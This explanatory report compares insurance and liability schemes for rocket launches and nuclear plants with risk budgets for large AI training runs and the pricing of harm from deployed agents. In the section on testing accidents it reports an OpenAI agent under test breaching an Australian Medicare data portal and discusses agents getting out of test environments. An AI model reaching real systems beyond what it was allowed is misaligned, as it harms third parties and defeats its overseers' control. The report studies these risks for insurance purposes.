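To find M, analysts simulate ways the rocket might fail, track where the debris would land, and count the people it might injure or kill. They then multiply the number of casualties by $3 million, the figure the FAA has used since 1986, and add the property damage. In a hypothetical case with 30 casualties at the threshold and $10 million of property damage, M would be $100 million. If the analysts instead used $7.5 million per casualty, the value that the US emergency agency FEMA put on a life in 2020, M would be $235 million, and the operator would have to buy more than twice as much insurance even though the rocket was no more dangerous.

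The probability threshold is also partly a matter of convenience. The FAA's *Part 440 Financial Responsibility* (2024), written by a committee from the aerospace and aviation industries, quotes the agency's reasoning from 1996. The FAA believed that a launch from a federal site had at most about a 1 in a million chance of injuring an outsider. A threshold of 1 in a million would have made M zero, so nobody would have needed insurance, and the agency did not think Congress had intended that. It chose 1 in 10 million because that produced a measurable sum.

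The committee wants to move the threshold to 1 in a million, which would lower the insurance that its industry has to buy. It argues that the FAA's present methods would no longer give zero, and that about 1,000 US launches since 1986 have injured no uninvolved third party. That record is far too short to settle the question, because 1,000 launches without an injury show, with 95% confidence, only that the chance of an injury is below about 1 in 330 per launch. The case for either threshold therefore depends on the simulations, and the committee complains that the FAA refused it full access to the contractor's reports on them.

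The launch company must then show that it can pay up to M, usually by buying insurance. The required cover for third-party claims is capped at $500 million, or at the most that the world market offers at a reasonable cost if that is less. The cap for government property is $100 million. The committee reports that M is often around $100 million, but Zafar reports in *SpaceX Gets FAA Starship Flight 9 Approval* that the FAA required $500 million of cover for a test flight of SpaceX's very large Starship.

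The regulations also address the problem that the owners at Vogtle could not solve, by requiring the insurer to pay even if the launch company goes bankrupt or stops paying its premiums. The policy must also protect the satellite owner, the contractors on both sides and the government, so a victim can sue any of them and still recover from the same policy.

These parties waive their claims against one another. Each is responsible for damage to its own property and injuries to its own employees, regardless of fault, and must get the same waiver from its contractors. A satellite owner whose satellite burns with the rocket cannot sue the launch company, so it has to insure the satellite or accept the loss. If the launch company does not get a subcontractor's waiver and the subcontractor sues the satellite owner, the launch company must cover the claim. The waivers do not cover wilful misconduct.

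The federal government may cover claims above the required insurance, up to $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars. The limit rises with inflation, and *Commercial Space Launches*, from the US Congress's audit office (GAO), put it at about $2.7 billion as of 2012. Congress would first have to decide whether to provide the money at all, as Ground Based Space Matters' *U.S. Space Launch and Reentry "Indemnification"* (2018) points out, although people often call this layer an indemnity. The president must send Congress a compensation plan within 90 days of a court finding that liability may exceed the required cover, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the statute, *Title 51, §50915*. The arrangement applies only to licences whose complete applications arrive by 30 September 2028, a deadline that Congress extended from 2025, as SpaceNews reported.

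Neither a launch company nor a victim can treat this layer as an insurance policy. It is also unclear how the layer would work in practice, because third-party claims have been a small fraction of the insurance that companies had to hold. When debris from a Starship test fell over the Turks and Caicos Islands in January 2025, the FAA confirmed one report of minor damage to a vehicle.

### Nuclear operation: the whole industry pays

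The 1957 Price-Anderson Act covers members of the public for injuries and property damage from accidents at nuclear plants. Congress had to create a separate source of money for these claims because ordinary American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents.

The Act channels the cost to nuclear plant operators. If a faulty valve causes an accident, victims may still sue the firm that made it, but the operator's cover pays on behalf of anyone who is legally liable. Suppliers therefore don't each need their own nuclear insurance, and victims don't have to find a company that is both at fault and able to pay. Many other countries go further and make the operator the only party that victims can sue. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), a study of insurance for frontier AI, argues that channelling works especially well where insurers also oversee safety.

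The figures below come from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, dated July 2025. The totals come from multiplying its rounded amounts.

| Source of money | Calculation | Largest amount |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance for the site | One policy per site | $500 million |
| Retrospective premiums | 95 reactors × $158 million | $15.0 billion |
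| Surcharge if that is not enough | 95 reactors × $7.9 million | $0.75 billion |
| Total | | About $16.3 billion |

Each operator buys the $500 million policy in advance from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of US insurance companies. In 2025 the average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million. Leaving aside smaller claims, expenses and investment income, that premium would cover one full $500 million loss about every 450 years of operation. According to American Nuclear Insurers' *Insurance*, the limit applies to the whole life of the policy, so each claim paid reduces what is left for later ones.

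Operators pay none of the retrospective premiums until the damages from an accident exceed the coverage of the site's own policy. Then every operator owes an equal share for each of its large reactors, wherever the accident happened, and pays in annual instalments. The Congressional Research Service (2025) describes this as self-insurance by the industry. A company with 20 reactors could owe $3.3 billion, including the surcharge, for an accident at a competitor's plant, so it has a direct financial interest in how safely its competitors operate.

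The arrangement avoids the cost of keeping $15 billion idle, but it depends on the operators' ability to pay after a disaster. If regulators responded to an accident by closing other reactors of the same type, their owners would lose revenue just when they had to pay. Paying in instalments would help, but could delay compensation to victims. If claims seem likely to use more than 15% of the funds, a federal court must approve a plan that sets which claims are paid first.

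Beyond the limit, operators owe nothing under the scheme, and Congress has committed only to decide whether further disaster relief is needed. In a hypothetical accident that caused $50 billion of damage to the public, almost $34 billion would depend on that decision. The limit was a concession to encourage private investment. Congress has since extended the Act to the end of 2065.

The most serious test so far came in 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The insurers had $140 million of cover available. They advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes and reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. The last lawsuits ended in 2003, and claims and legal costs came to about $71 million. The accident shows that the private insurance can pay quickly, but no accident has yet required the retrospective premiums.

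The Price-Anderson Act does not cover damage to the plant itself. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC worried that an operator might be unable to clean up its own site. It now requires at least $1.06 billion of separate property insurance at each reactor site.

### What the workable arrangements share

In the drilling, launch and nuclear arrangements, people can usually tell whether a loss is covered before they know whose fault it was. The BP contract divided liability at the surface of the water. A nuclear policy covers a named site and the transport of material to and from it. Insurance for an orbital launch runs until at least 30 days after the rocket ignites, and under the regulations, later claims fall to the conditional federal layer.

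These industries also have few enough parties for each to know what the others have promised. A launch company can collect waivers from its satellite owners and contractors before launch. The nuclear operators share one insurance pool and one regulator, which can tell them at any time what they would owe.

The upper layers of the launch and nuclear schemes have a calculable maximum that the payers will owe, but the damage may exceed it. The nuclear maximum depends on the number of reactors, so it would fall if operators retired some of them and left the pool, even if the remaining reactors were no safer. Governments accept this possible shortfall in order to have the industry, and leave victims of a sufficiently large accident to rely on a later political decision.

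BP's indemnity had no such ceiling. It was valuable to Transocean because BP was large enough to pay tens of billions of dollars and stay in business. If a small exploration company had owned the well and signed the same contract, Transocean would have had the same legal right to an indemnity, but the spill would have bankrupted the company that owed it.

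## What would a risk budget for a large training run contain?

In a training run, a developer passes an enormous amount of data through a model, using thousands of chips for weeks or months, until the model has its basic abilities. The developer spends most of the money before anyone knows how well the model will work. Until then, the developer can share the risk only with its suppliers, lenders, investors and the customers of its earlier models.

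A risk register for a run might have the seven entries below. The budget column distinguishes costs that are certain to arise, costs that a contingency can cover, and costs too rare and variable for an ordinary contingency.

| Risk | Cause, event and effect | Place in the budget | Who pays first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware interruptions and silent errors | Chips and cables fail, so the run stops or continues with wrong numbers | Base estimate | Developer |
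| Late capacity | Power, permits or chips come late, so the run waits or moves to dearer machines | Contingency | Developer, and a supplier that earns nothing until it delivers |
| Restarted run | Engineers find an old fault in the data or code, so weeks of training are wasted | Contingency | Developer |
| Weaker model than planned | Extra computing brings less improvement than expected, so customers choose a rival | Contingency for retraining | Developer and its investors |
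| Delay | A regulator orders a pause or the developer chooses one, so machines stand idle | Contingency | Developer |
| Security breach | An intruder copies the trained model, so rivals or criminals can run it | Separate reserve | Developer, and anyone harmed by misuse |
| Harm during testing | An agent under test gets into a real system and disrupts it | Separate reserve | The third party, until it can claim |

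Frontier developers do not appear to publish registers like this one, and the evidence for the probabilities is very uneven.

### Failures during the run

Hardware interruptions have the best data. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, according to its 2024 report on the model. That cluster is small by current standards, but the arithmetic still applies. The developer regularly saves a copy of the partly trained model, called a checkpoint. After a failure the run goes back to the last checkpoint, losing on average half the time between checkpoints plus the time it takes to restart. Roughly, then,

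share of time lost = (half the checkpoint interval + restart time) ÷ time between failures

Suppose the developer saves a checkpoint every 10 minutes and needs 10 minutes to restart (invented figures). Each failure would lose 15 minutes on average, so with Meta's failure rate the run would lose about 8% of its time. A cluster ten times as large, with equally reliable parts, would fail about every 19 minutes and lose most of its time. Larger clusters therefore need much faster recovery. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reported in 2025 that a three-month job on 9,600 chips had spent 97% of its time on useful training. At $3.1 billion a month, the full fee for machines under one of Anthropic's contracts, losing the other 3% would waste $93 million a month. Comparable figures for the much larger clusters of 2026 are hard to find.

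Some faulty chips return wrong results without stopping. Meta blamed six of its 419 interruptions on such silent errors, but that count includes only errors that someone noticed. If engineers discover a silent error late, or a mistake in the data or code, they may have to discard everything the run has done since it occurred. In a hypothetical case, a developer uses half of a $3.1 billion-a-month cluster for a run and discovers a fault three weeks after the fault began. Going back to the last sound checkpoint would waste about $1.1 billion of computing. Developers rarely announce restarts, so there is no public restart rate for calculating the expected loss.

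A run can also finish without trouble and produce a disappointing model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was received as a disappointment in February 2025. Josh You of the research group Epoch AI told Transformer he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. OpenAI then used less computing for the first stage of training GPT-5. One well-known disappointment isn't enough to estimate a probability, particularly since later models began improving again.

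The lost sales may exceed the cost of the wasted computing. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026, but grew by only 45% in the third, to $16.8 billion. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, links the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with OpenAI's, though he also mentions customers' objections to data retention and a possible seasonal dip. Outsiders can't tell how much each contributed. A 10% shortfall in a quarter of that size would be about $1.7 billion.

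### Which computing bills are fixed?

The cost of a late or postponed run depends heavily on the developer's computing contracts. Many are take-or-pay, so the buyer pays for capacity whether or not it uses it. Anthropic's agreement with Google sets a minimum spend, and "if our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference", the company wrote in a draft prospectus that Reuters saw and CNA quoted in *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. Its agreement with Amazon has similar terms.

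Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) lists the sums and exit terms for each deal.

| Supplier | Amount | Does Anthropic have to pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion in rent for chips, before interest | Yes, unless there is a default |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion, to July 2033 | Yes, regardless of use |
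| Amazon | At least $110 billion, to April 2036 | Yes, regardless of use |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion, to May 2033 | Yes, except for capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion, into 2033 | Only as Nscale delivers and Anthropic accepts the capacity |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion, into 2034 | Mostly only if Lambda secures its building in time |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | Only until one side ends the contracts |
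| AMD | Probably more than $20 billion | No fixed sum in dollars |
| Google and other providers of Google's chips | $125–150 billion, for delivery in 2028–2031 | Depends on what the providers make available |

The first four rows add up to about $431 billion that Anthropic owes even if it has no use for the machines, provided the suppliers perform. Nscale and Lambda could add $86 billion, but they first have to build or secure the capacity. The rest, between $266 billion and $291 billion, is potential spending.

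Newspapers have published totals for Anthropic's computing commitments from about $450 billion to more than $900 billion, largely because they counted different things. In September, Reuters reported at least $518 billion with six partners, about 80% of it fixed. Its figures for Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Broadcom, SpaceX and AMD add up to $518 billion, and the first four make up 80% of that. MarketWatch's October total of $807 billion matches the upper end of the total in the table. Compared with the September list, it adds Nscale, Lambda and the estimated deliveries for 2028–2031, and includes larger sums for three of the original partners. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) warns against reading the $807 billion as fixed liabilities. The fixed part rose by only about $17 billion between the two lists, so its share of the total fell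 from about 80% to a little over half.

The timing of Anthropic's spending commitments matters more for a training run's risk budget than their total, because a bill due in 2040 can't make a run in 2027 more expensive. The published totals also cover different things. The Wall Street Journal's figure of about $450 billion, quoted by thezvi, covers cloud agreements. Fortune added $417 billion of agreements to the capacity reserved for 2028–2031 and reached $542–567 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. The October filing left the total blank. After Anthropic updated the filing, UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* repeated that figure from Fortune, for spending through 2045. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gave $900.9 billion for long-term purchases and leases,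 "mostly" for computing, plus $150–175 billion without fixed dollar commitments. About half of the $900.9 billion falls due by 2030.

The published total of a compute contract can be much larger than the amount the buyer has committed to pay, as Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX show. Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers the full capacity, probably in December 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) reports that neither side can cancel until the initial periods end in January and March 2027, after which 90 days' notice is enough. If Anthropic gave notice on the earliest dates, the contracts would end in late April and late June. Even at the full fee for all seven months from December to June, it would pay less than $22 billion over that time, under a fifth of the $120.5 billion maximum.

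The original deal had the same feature. SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), set the fee at $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 and let either party leave with 90 days' notice. The fees would total roughly $45 billion over the full term, but Barchart's *The 180-Day Lease Holding Up SpaceX's $2 Trillion IPO* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, described the agreement as a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice afterwards. The exit protects Anthropic from paying for years of idle machines. It also lets SpaceX take the machines back, which Musk has said it would be willing to do, though he expects the opposite.

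Late delivery is the reverse problem. Under the Nscale terms, a late data centre earns its owner nothing, and Anthropic can leave if Nscale misses its delivery or availability targets. This shifts the construction risk to the party that can manage it, but Anthropic still has to find other machines. When demand exceeds its capacity, it buys short-term computing, usually at a higher unit cost. If $500 million a month of capacity came three months late and replacements cost 30% more (invented figures), Anthropic would pay an extra $450 million. In its filing, Anthropic warns of delays from permits, power connections, lawsuits and chip shortages, but doesn't say how often they occur. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, long enough for either side's plans to change.

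### What does a delay cost?

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted stronger security and a better-aligned model. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) adds that dozens of engineers had moved from capability work to safety and security, with more than 100 other employees following. It also reports that smaller-scale research continued.

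A delay does not increase the bill under a take-or-pay contract. It means that the developer gets less for the same money. The waste is

cost of delay = monthly fee × months of delay × share of capacity left idle

As a rough indication of scale, six weeks at SpaceX's full fee of $3.1 billion a month would cost about $4.3 billion if every machine stood idle, $2.1 billion if half did, and $430 million if a tenth did. Anthropic has not published the idle share or said which supplier's chips the postponed run would have used. SpaceX also did not expect to deliver its full capacity until December, so the fee in November was probably lower.

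The idle share may well have been small. Anthropic runs its computing as a single pool for research, training and customers, and says customers want more than it can supply. Chips waiting for a training run could be used to serve customers or run smaller experiments. An upper limit is harder to find, but You estimated in 2025 that a training run as large as older trends implied would have occupied about half of OpenAI's chips for three months. He thought committing that many to one run would be "pretty irresponsible", so half is probably a high estimate of the share a postponed run could leave free.

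The formula leaves out the value of being early. Anthropic kept its model Mythos from general release between February and June 2026, and Amodei later wrote that this probably gave up "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. A developer that gives its waiting chips other work can have an idle share of zero and still lose customers to a rival that trains first. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the day the six-week delay made headlines, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

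Outsiders also cannot check when the run would otherwise have started. Tech Trenches notes that the October prospectus had already disclosed a recent decision to delay a new model for "more than a month" to protect it against theft. The legal risk of making a false statement in a prospectus is a reason to believe that Anthropic did postpone something, but only the company knows the original schedule.

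OpenAI made a similar choice in 2026, pausing its largest training run for a few weeks after finding that its model Astra was extremely good at hacking, according to *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026). Two such pauses among a few frontier developers in one year are too few to establish a rate, but they make it hard to justify a near-zero probability of a pause.

The OpenAI pause also shows why the entries in the register are not independent. A model that hacks better than expected is more valuable to a thief and more dangerous during testing. Both are reasons to stop and add safeguards, so a capability above the forecast can be expensive too.

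There is little evidence for estimating delays imposed by regulators. Amodei has asked Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build its successor. At $3.1 billion a month, that wait would waste between $6.1 billion and $9.2 billion if all the machines stood idle. The loss would be smaller if the rule exempted safety and security work, as Anthropic's voluntary 14-day version does, and if customers used the rest of the capacity. If such a rule became law, the wait would be certain, so its cost would belong in the base estimate. Amodei also supports giving a regulator the power to ban a model's release, which would create a separate risk that the developer pays for an entire run and has nothing new to sell.

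### Who pays for machines that nobody uses?

Anthropic bears the cost of idle capacity first under its fixed contracts, and its ability to do so depends on its revenue and its investors. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals by stated amount would cost an average of about $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered everything. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 ran at about $67 billion a year. The company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and bank credit on 30 September and raised $81.3 billion from its share offering in November. Together, these equal about half of its $431 billion in fixed commitments, before any future income. Its bonds are rated BB+, one step below investment grade, so lenders see some chance that Anthropic will not pay.

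As with Westinghouse's fixed price at Vogtle, a supplier's take-or-pay contract is worth only what the buyer can pay. Broadcom has gone further and guaranteed part of the value of its own chips. In October 2026, three banks and the investment firm Blackstone arranged $63 billion for a new company that will buy Broadcom's equipment and lease it to Anthropic, Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026) reports. About $43.5 billion of this is senior debt, which the company must repay first. If Anthropic fails to pay its rent, Broadcom has promised to make up some of the difference between the debt and the price that the used equipment fetches. As UA.News describes the formula,

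Broadcom's payment = 72.5% of the outstanding amount − sale price of the equipment

with no payment if the result is negative. In an invented case, Anthropic defaults with $50 billion outstanding, and the chips sell for $20 billion. Broadcom pays $16.25 billion, and the lenders lose the remaining $13.75 billion. Broadcom's maximum liability is about $43 billion, which it would owe if the equipment were worth nothing. It had already given a guarantee of up to $29 billion in an earlier $35 billion deal for Anthropic's chips.

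This kind of promise is called a residual-value guarantee, because it covers what an asset is worth at the end of a lease or after a default. The guarantor is most likely to have to pay at a bad time for its own business. Anthropic would probably default only if demand for AI had fallen or a rival had taken much of its business. In a general slump, used chips would sell for little, and Broadcom's new ones would be hard to sell too. Andrew Giudici of the rating agency KBRA also told Fortune that Google's specialised chips, which Broadcom produces, would be harder to lease to someone else than Nvidia's, because fewer customers can use them.

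Broadcom's other dealings with Anthropic increase this exposure. Anthropic can borrow some of its rent from Broadcom, its supplier, by issuing it up to $42 billion of notes. The notes normally carry 9% interest. If Anthropic misses certain revenue targets, the rate rises to 13%, and Broadcom may convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price. Anthropic's shareholders would then bear part of the loss, because $1 billion of notes would buy shares worth about $1.18 billion. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School warned that supplier guarantees may protect individual lenders while concentrating risk in the wider financial system. Moody's, another rating agency, considers Broadcom very strong but said the danger would grow if it did several such deals within a short time.

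The company that uses a data centre can give the guarantee instead. In October 2025, Meta put its Hyperion site in Louisiana into a joint venture that is 80% owned by funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital. Meta leases the site back for an initial four years and can extend the lease. If it leaves during the first 16 years of operation and the site has lost enough value, it must make a capped payment to the venture. Meta can therefore stop renting the site long before the guarantee expires. This arrangement is better for the venture's investors than Broadcom's in one respect, because Meta's ability to pay does not depend mainly on selling AI chips.

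Customers pay for failed and idle computing through prices. Tom's Hardware calculates that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving its customers, or 66 cents after partner fees and marketing. That margin helps fund research and training, including runs with disappointing results. Competition limits how much more Anthropic can charge after an expensive mistake, because customers have no reason to pay extra for a developer's bad luck.

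The timing of payments also matters. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that nearly 12,000 organisations spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic and that many customers pay by use. Customers who pay by use can cut their spending within days, while Anthropic's minimum commitments to Google and Amazon last into the 2030s. If large customers prepaid or accepted minimum commitments, they would take on some of the risk of idle machines, presumably in return for a discount or guaranteed capacity. Customers that prepaid would also bear the risk that the developer fails.

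### Theft and accidents in testing

A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model without paying for the training. The developer still has its copy, so its loss is the sales lost to whoever uses the stolen copy, plus any harm that follows. No public case reliably shows how much the theft of a frontier model costs. Spending on prevention is easier to see. Anthropic, for example, now trains sensitive models on isolated clusters, has dealt with more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, and is replacing other companies' software components with its own.

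A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities by collecting its answers and training on them. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in 2026 came from customers who broke its terms of service, and Mint thinks these customers probably include other AI developers. On revenue of $33 billion in the first nine months, that would be $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. This suggests that the risk register should include customers as well as intruders, although the figure is money Anthropic received and doesn't measure the loss from copying.

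Accidents in testing are the hardest entry to share. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a portal for data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Neither OpenAI nor the government seems to have published a cost. Even when a breach does little damage, the system's owner usually has to find out what was accessed, fix the vulnerability and tell the people affected. This work need not appear in the developer's accounts.

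A customer whose agent causes harm has a contract with the developer and earns something from using the model, but someone whose system is damaged in a developer's test has neither. No price could have included the risk, there is no customer to indemnify anyone, and the system's owner had no chance to refuse. The developer chooses the test, sets its limits and learns from the result, which are reasons for it to pay. In practice the victim bears the loss until it discovers the cause, which took about three months in the Australian case.

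A developer could show that it has money for third-party claims before it tests an agent that might reach the internet, as a rocket company does before a test flight. To decide how much it needs, it would have to estimate how often agents get out of the test environment and how much harm they could do. The Medicare breach is one event it could use for that estimate, but its cost has not been published.

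## How can the expected cost of harm from a deployed model be estimated?

The expected loss from a deployed model depends on how often it causes harm and how much each incident costs. A car insurer can estimate both from millions of past claims, but nobody has such a history for AI agents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) notes that public databases of AI incidents rarely record what an incident cost. Researchers have tried to make up for the missing data with tests of the customer's system, records of what agents did, and experts' judgements about how attackers would use a model.

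### The price of a known risk

Suppose, using invented figures, that a customer's agents carry out a million tasks a year and make one error costing $50,000 in every 100,000 tasks. The customer can expect ten such errors a year, so its expected loss is $500,000 a year, or $0.50 a task.

An insurer or developer that agreed to pay for these errors would charge more than $0.50. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, use this formula:

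premium = (1 + θ) × expected loss + λ × average loss in the worst 5% of cases

The loading θ pays for expenses and profit, and λ sets the charge for keeping money ready for the worst cases. In the worst 5% of years, the customer would have about 17 errors on average, costing $0.85 million. With θ at 30% and λ at one tenth,

premium = 1.3 × $500,000 + 0.1 × $850,000 = $735,000

or $0.74 a task. That would pay for 14 errors, which is enough in about 92% of years.

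A customer with only 10,000 tasks a year would pay more per task. Its expected loss is $5,000, but its worst 5% of years all include at least one error, so the same formula gives a premium of about $12,000, or $1.20 a task. A party that covered a hundred such customers, with a million tasks between them, could charge each one $0.74 a task.

The price also depends on the terms of the cover. A deductible is the part of each loss the customer pays before the cover begins, and a limit is the most the other party will pay. The table applies the same formula to the invented customer under different terms, then adds a 1% chance each year of a single $20 million loss.

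| Terms | Expected payout | Premium | Premium per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cover | $500,000 | $735,000 | $0.74 |
| Customer pays the first $10,000 of each error | $400,000 | $588,000 | $0.59 |
| Payout limited to $750,000 a year | $495,000 | $718,000 | $0.72 |
| Full cover, with the $20 million risk added | $700,000 | $1,390,000 | $1.39 |
| Same risk, payout limited to $750,000 a year | $497,000 | $722,000 | $0.72 |

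The deductible saves the customer $147,000 in premium and leaves it with an average of $100,000 a year in easily predictable costs. The limit has little effect when all the errors are small. With the $20 million risk included, the limit nearly halves the premium, but only because the customer bears almost all of that loss. Two quotes of $0.72 can therefore leave a customer with very different risks.

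All these prices depend on the error rate. If the agents really made one error per 50,000 tasks, the expected loss would be $1 million, and a party that had charged $735,000 would lose money in about nine years out of ten.

### Tests in place of claims data

Trout and colleagues, who include insurers, academics and employees of AI companies, propose a way to set premiums before claims data exist. Their formula is

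premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Severity, probability and exposure (the amount of use) together give the expected loss. Insurers often estimate exposure from a company's revenue, but a firm that occasionally uses a model to summarise documents may have the same revenue as one that runs many AI customer-service agents. Trout and colleagues would prefer to count calls to the model or the volume of text it processes, which the developer already records.

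Insurers would estimate the probability of harm with performance tests, in which an evaluator runs the customer's own system through realistic work and counts the failures. They would first estimate severity from the cost of similar mistakes by people, since a leaked customer file costs about the same whether a person or an AI system leaked it. They would then refine that estimate with red teaming, in which testers try to make the system do as much damage as possible. If the testers cannot get an agent to make an unauthorised payment, for example, the insurer can assume a lower maximum loss.

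The other terms adjust this estimate. The system term depends on features such as the agent's safeguards and whether it acts or only recommends. The sector term is higher for an agent used in a brokerage than for one that manages a shop's stock, and the accumulation term adds a charge for shared failures. Dividing by one minus the profit margin gives a premium that includes that margin.

In an invented example, a retailer's agent handles 200,000 customer conversations a year. It makes 10 wrong refunds in 20,000 test conversations, and each costs $400 on average. The expected annual loss is 200,000 × 1/2,000 × $400, or $40,000. The insurer sets the sector term at 0.9 and the accumulation term at 1.1. It sets the system term at 1.3 because the agent issues refunds without approval. With a 10% profit margin, the premium is $57,200. If the retailer required a person to approve large refunds and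 the system term fell to 1.0, the premium would be $44,000.

That is a discount of 23%. According to Trout and colleagues, cyber insurers offer discounts of up to 25% for excellent security, and nuclear insurers' premiums can differ by about 40% depending on engineers' safety reports. A customer can see from such discounts what a safeguard is worth to the insurer, but the insurer may be counting the same benefit twice. If the evaluator tested the retailer's agent with the approval step switched on, the step would already have reduced the number of wrong refunds in the test.

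The formula also has no separate term for the insurer's expenses. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026), which simulates companies deciding whether to adopt AI, builds its premium from the expected loss, a charge for unusually bad losses, and expenses. Separating expenses makes it easier to see how much of the price pays for risk.

Performance tests have two advantages over claims data. They measure the customer's own system, which may fail far more or less often than another system built on the same model, and they measure the current version. They are much less informative about rare errors. If an agent completes 10,000 test tasks without a costly error, its true error rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. For the customer with a million tasks and a cost of $50,000 per error, that would mean an expected loss of up to $15 million. An evaluator would need about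 300,000 tests without a costly error to show that the rate was no higher than the assumed 1 in 100,000, and the tests would have to resemble the real work.

Red teaming has a similar weakness. The worst damage testers achieve is a minimum for what the system can do, since a better attacker might achieve more. A hard restriction gives an insurer firmer evidence. If the payment system rejects any refund above $500 and any refund after the first 100 each day, the agent cannot refund more than $50,000 in a day, however it behaves.

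A test failure also does not always lead to a claim. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) converts a failure rate into an illustrative annual liability for a platform with about 3 million queries a year. It multiplies that rate by how common the relevant queries are, how often the law is enforced, and the damages a court might award. Each of these figures is uncertain, and the paper warns that there is no universal conversion from benchmark scores to real harm.

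Trout and colleagues call their formula schematic and do not give values for the adjustment terms, so nobody can yet check its prices against insurance claims. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, whose certification standard requires performance tests every quarter. The company would benefit if insurers adopted this approach, a conflict of interest that the report discloses.

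### Prices from records of agents' actions

An agent's log lists the files it read, the commands it ran and the data it changed. Xu and colleagues use such a record, which they call a trace, to estimate the loss from an individual task. Their loss formula is

expected claim = p × v × (1 − ρ) × average covered loss

The expected claim is p × v × (1 − ρ) × the covered loss, where p is the probability of a loss, v is a score from 0 to 1 for how clearly the record would show that the agent caused it, and ρ is the share that the customer agrees to keep. The covered loss is the amount above the deductible, up to the limit. In a hypothetical case, a task has a 1% chance of causing a $50,000 loss, v is 0.9, the customer keeps 20%, the deductible is $2,000 and the limit is $40,000. The loss exceeds the deductible by $48,000, so the covered loss is capped at $40,000, and the expected claim is 0.01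 × 0.9 × 0.8 × $40,000, or $288.

To find p, a program sorts the agent's actions into types and scores each one. The most important score is for irreversibility. It is 0 for reading a file, 0.9 for a completed financial transaction and 1 for a permanent deletion. The program multiplies it by a weighted sum of scores for how much the action could affect, how uncertain the agent was, when the action came in the task and how easily someone could trace the damage to it. An action that changes nothing therefore adds no risk. The task's overall score, R, is 60% of the average action score plus 40% of the average for the riskiest fifth of the actions, so one dangerous step among many harmless ones still counts heavily. A standard S-shaped curve then converts R into a probability:

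p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(3 − 6R))

In the paper's worked example, an agent must fix how a program reads dates and then update a live database. Its estimated probability of causing a loss stays between 5% and 6% while it reads files, edits one and runs a test. The probability jumps to 23% when the agent changes the database without a trial run, and ends at 22%. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453. Xu and colleagues calculate a premium of $12,324, using a 5% loading, a λ of 0.3 and $50 for administration.

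The paper seems to set the premium too low. It puts the average loss in the worst 5% of cases at $18,327. But if 22% of such tasks fail, the worst 5% are all failures and should cost at least $29,200 on average, which would raise the premium to about $15,600. At either price, the customer would do better to have an engineer check the update first, which the paper assumes would cost $80.

In a simulation of 25,000 tasks, when every user of a product paid the same premium, the price differed from the simulated expected loss by an average of $17,700 per task. When the price also reflected the customer, the task and the agent's actions, the average error fell to $569. Under the flat price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, while some financial users underpaid by as much as $55,000. If the low-risk customers left, the insurer would have to raise the price for the rest.

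The dollar amounts in the simulation are implausibly large for ordinary work. Financial tasks cause a loss 15% of the time, at an average of about $501,000, so the expected loss is about $75,000 per task, and few companies would run such an agent. A more serious problem is that the program first drew a hidden probability of failure for each task, then used it to generate both the agent's actions and the correct price. A method based on the actions was therefore bound to come close to that price. The scoring method did much less well on 5,000 real records of coding agents. Given one failed and one successful run, it would rate the failed run as riskier about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

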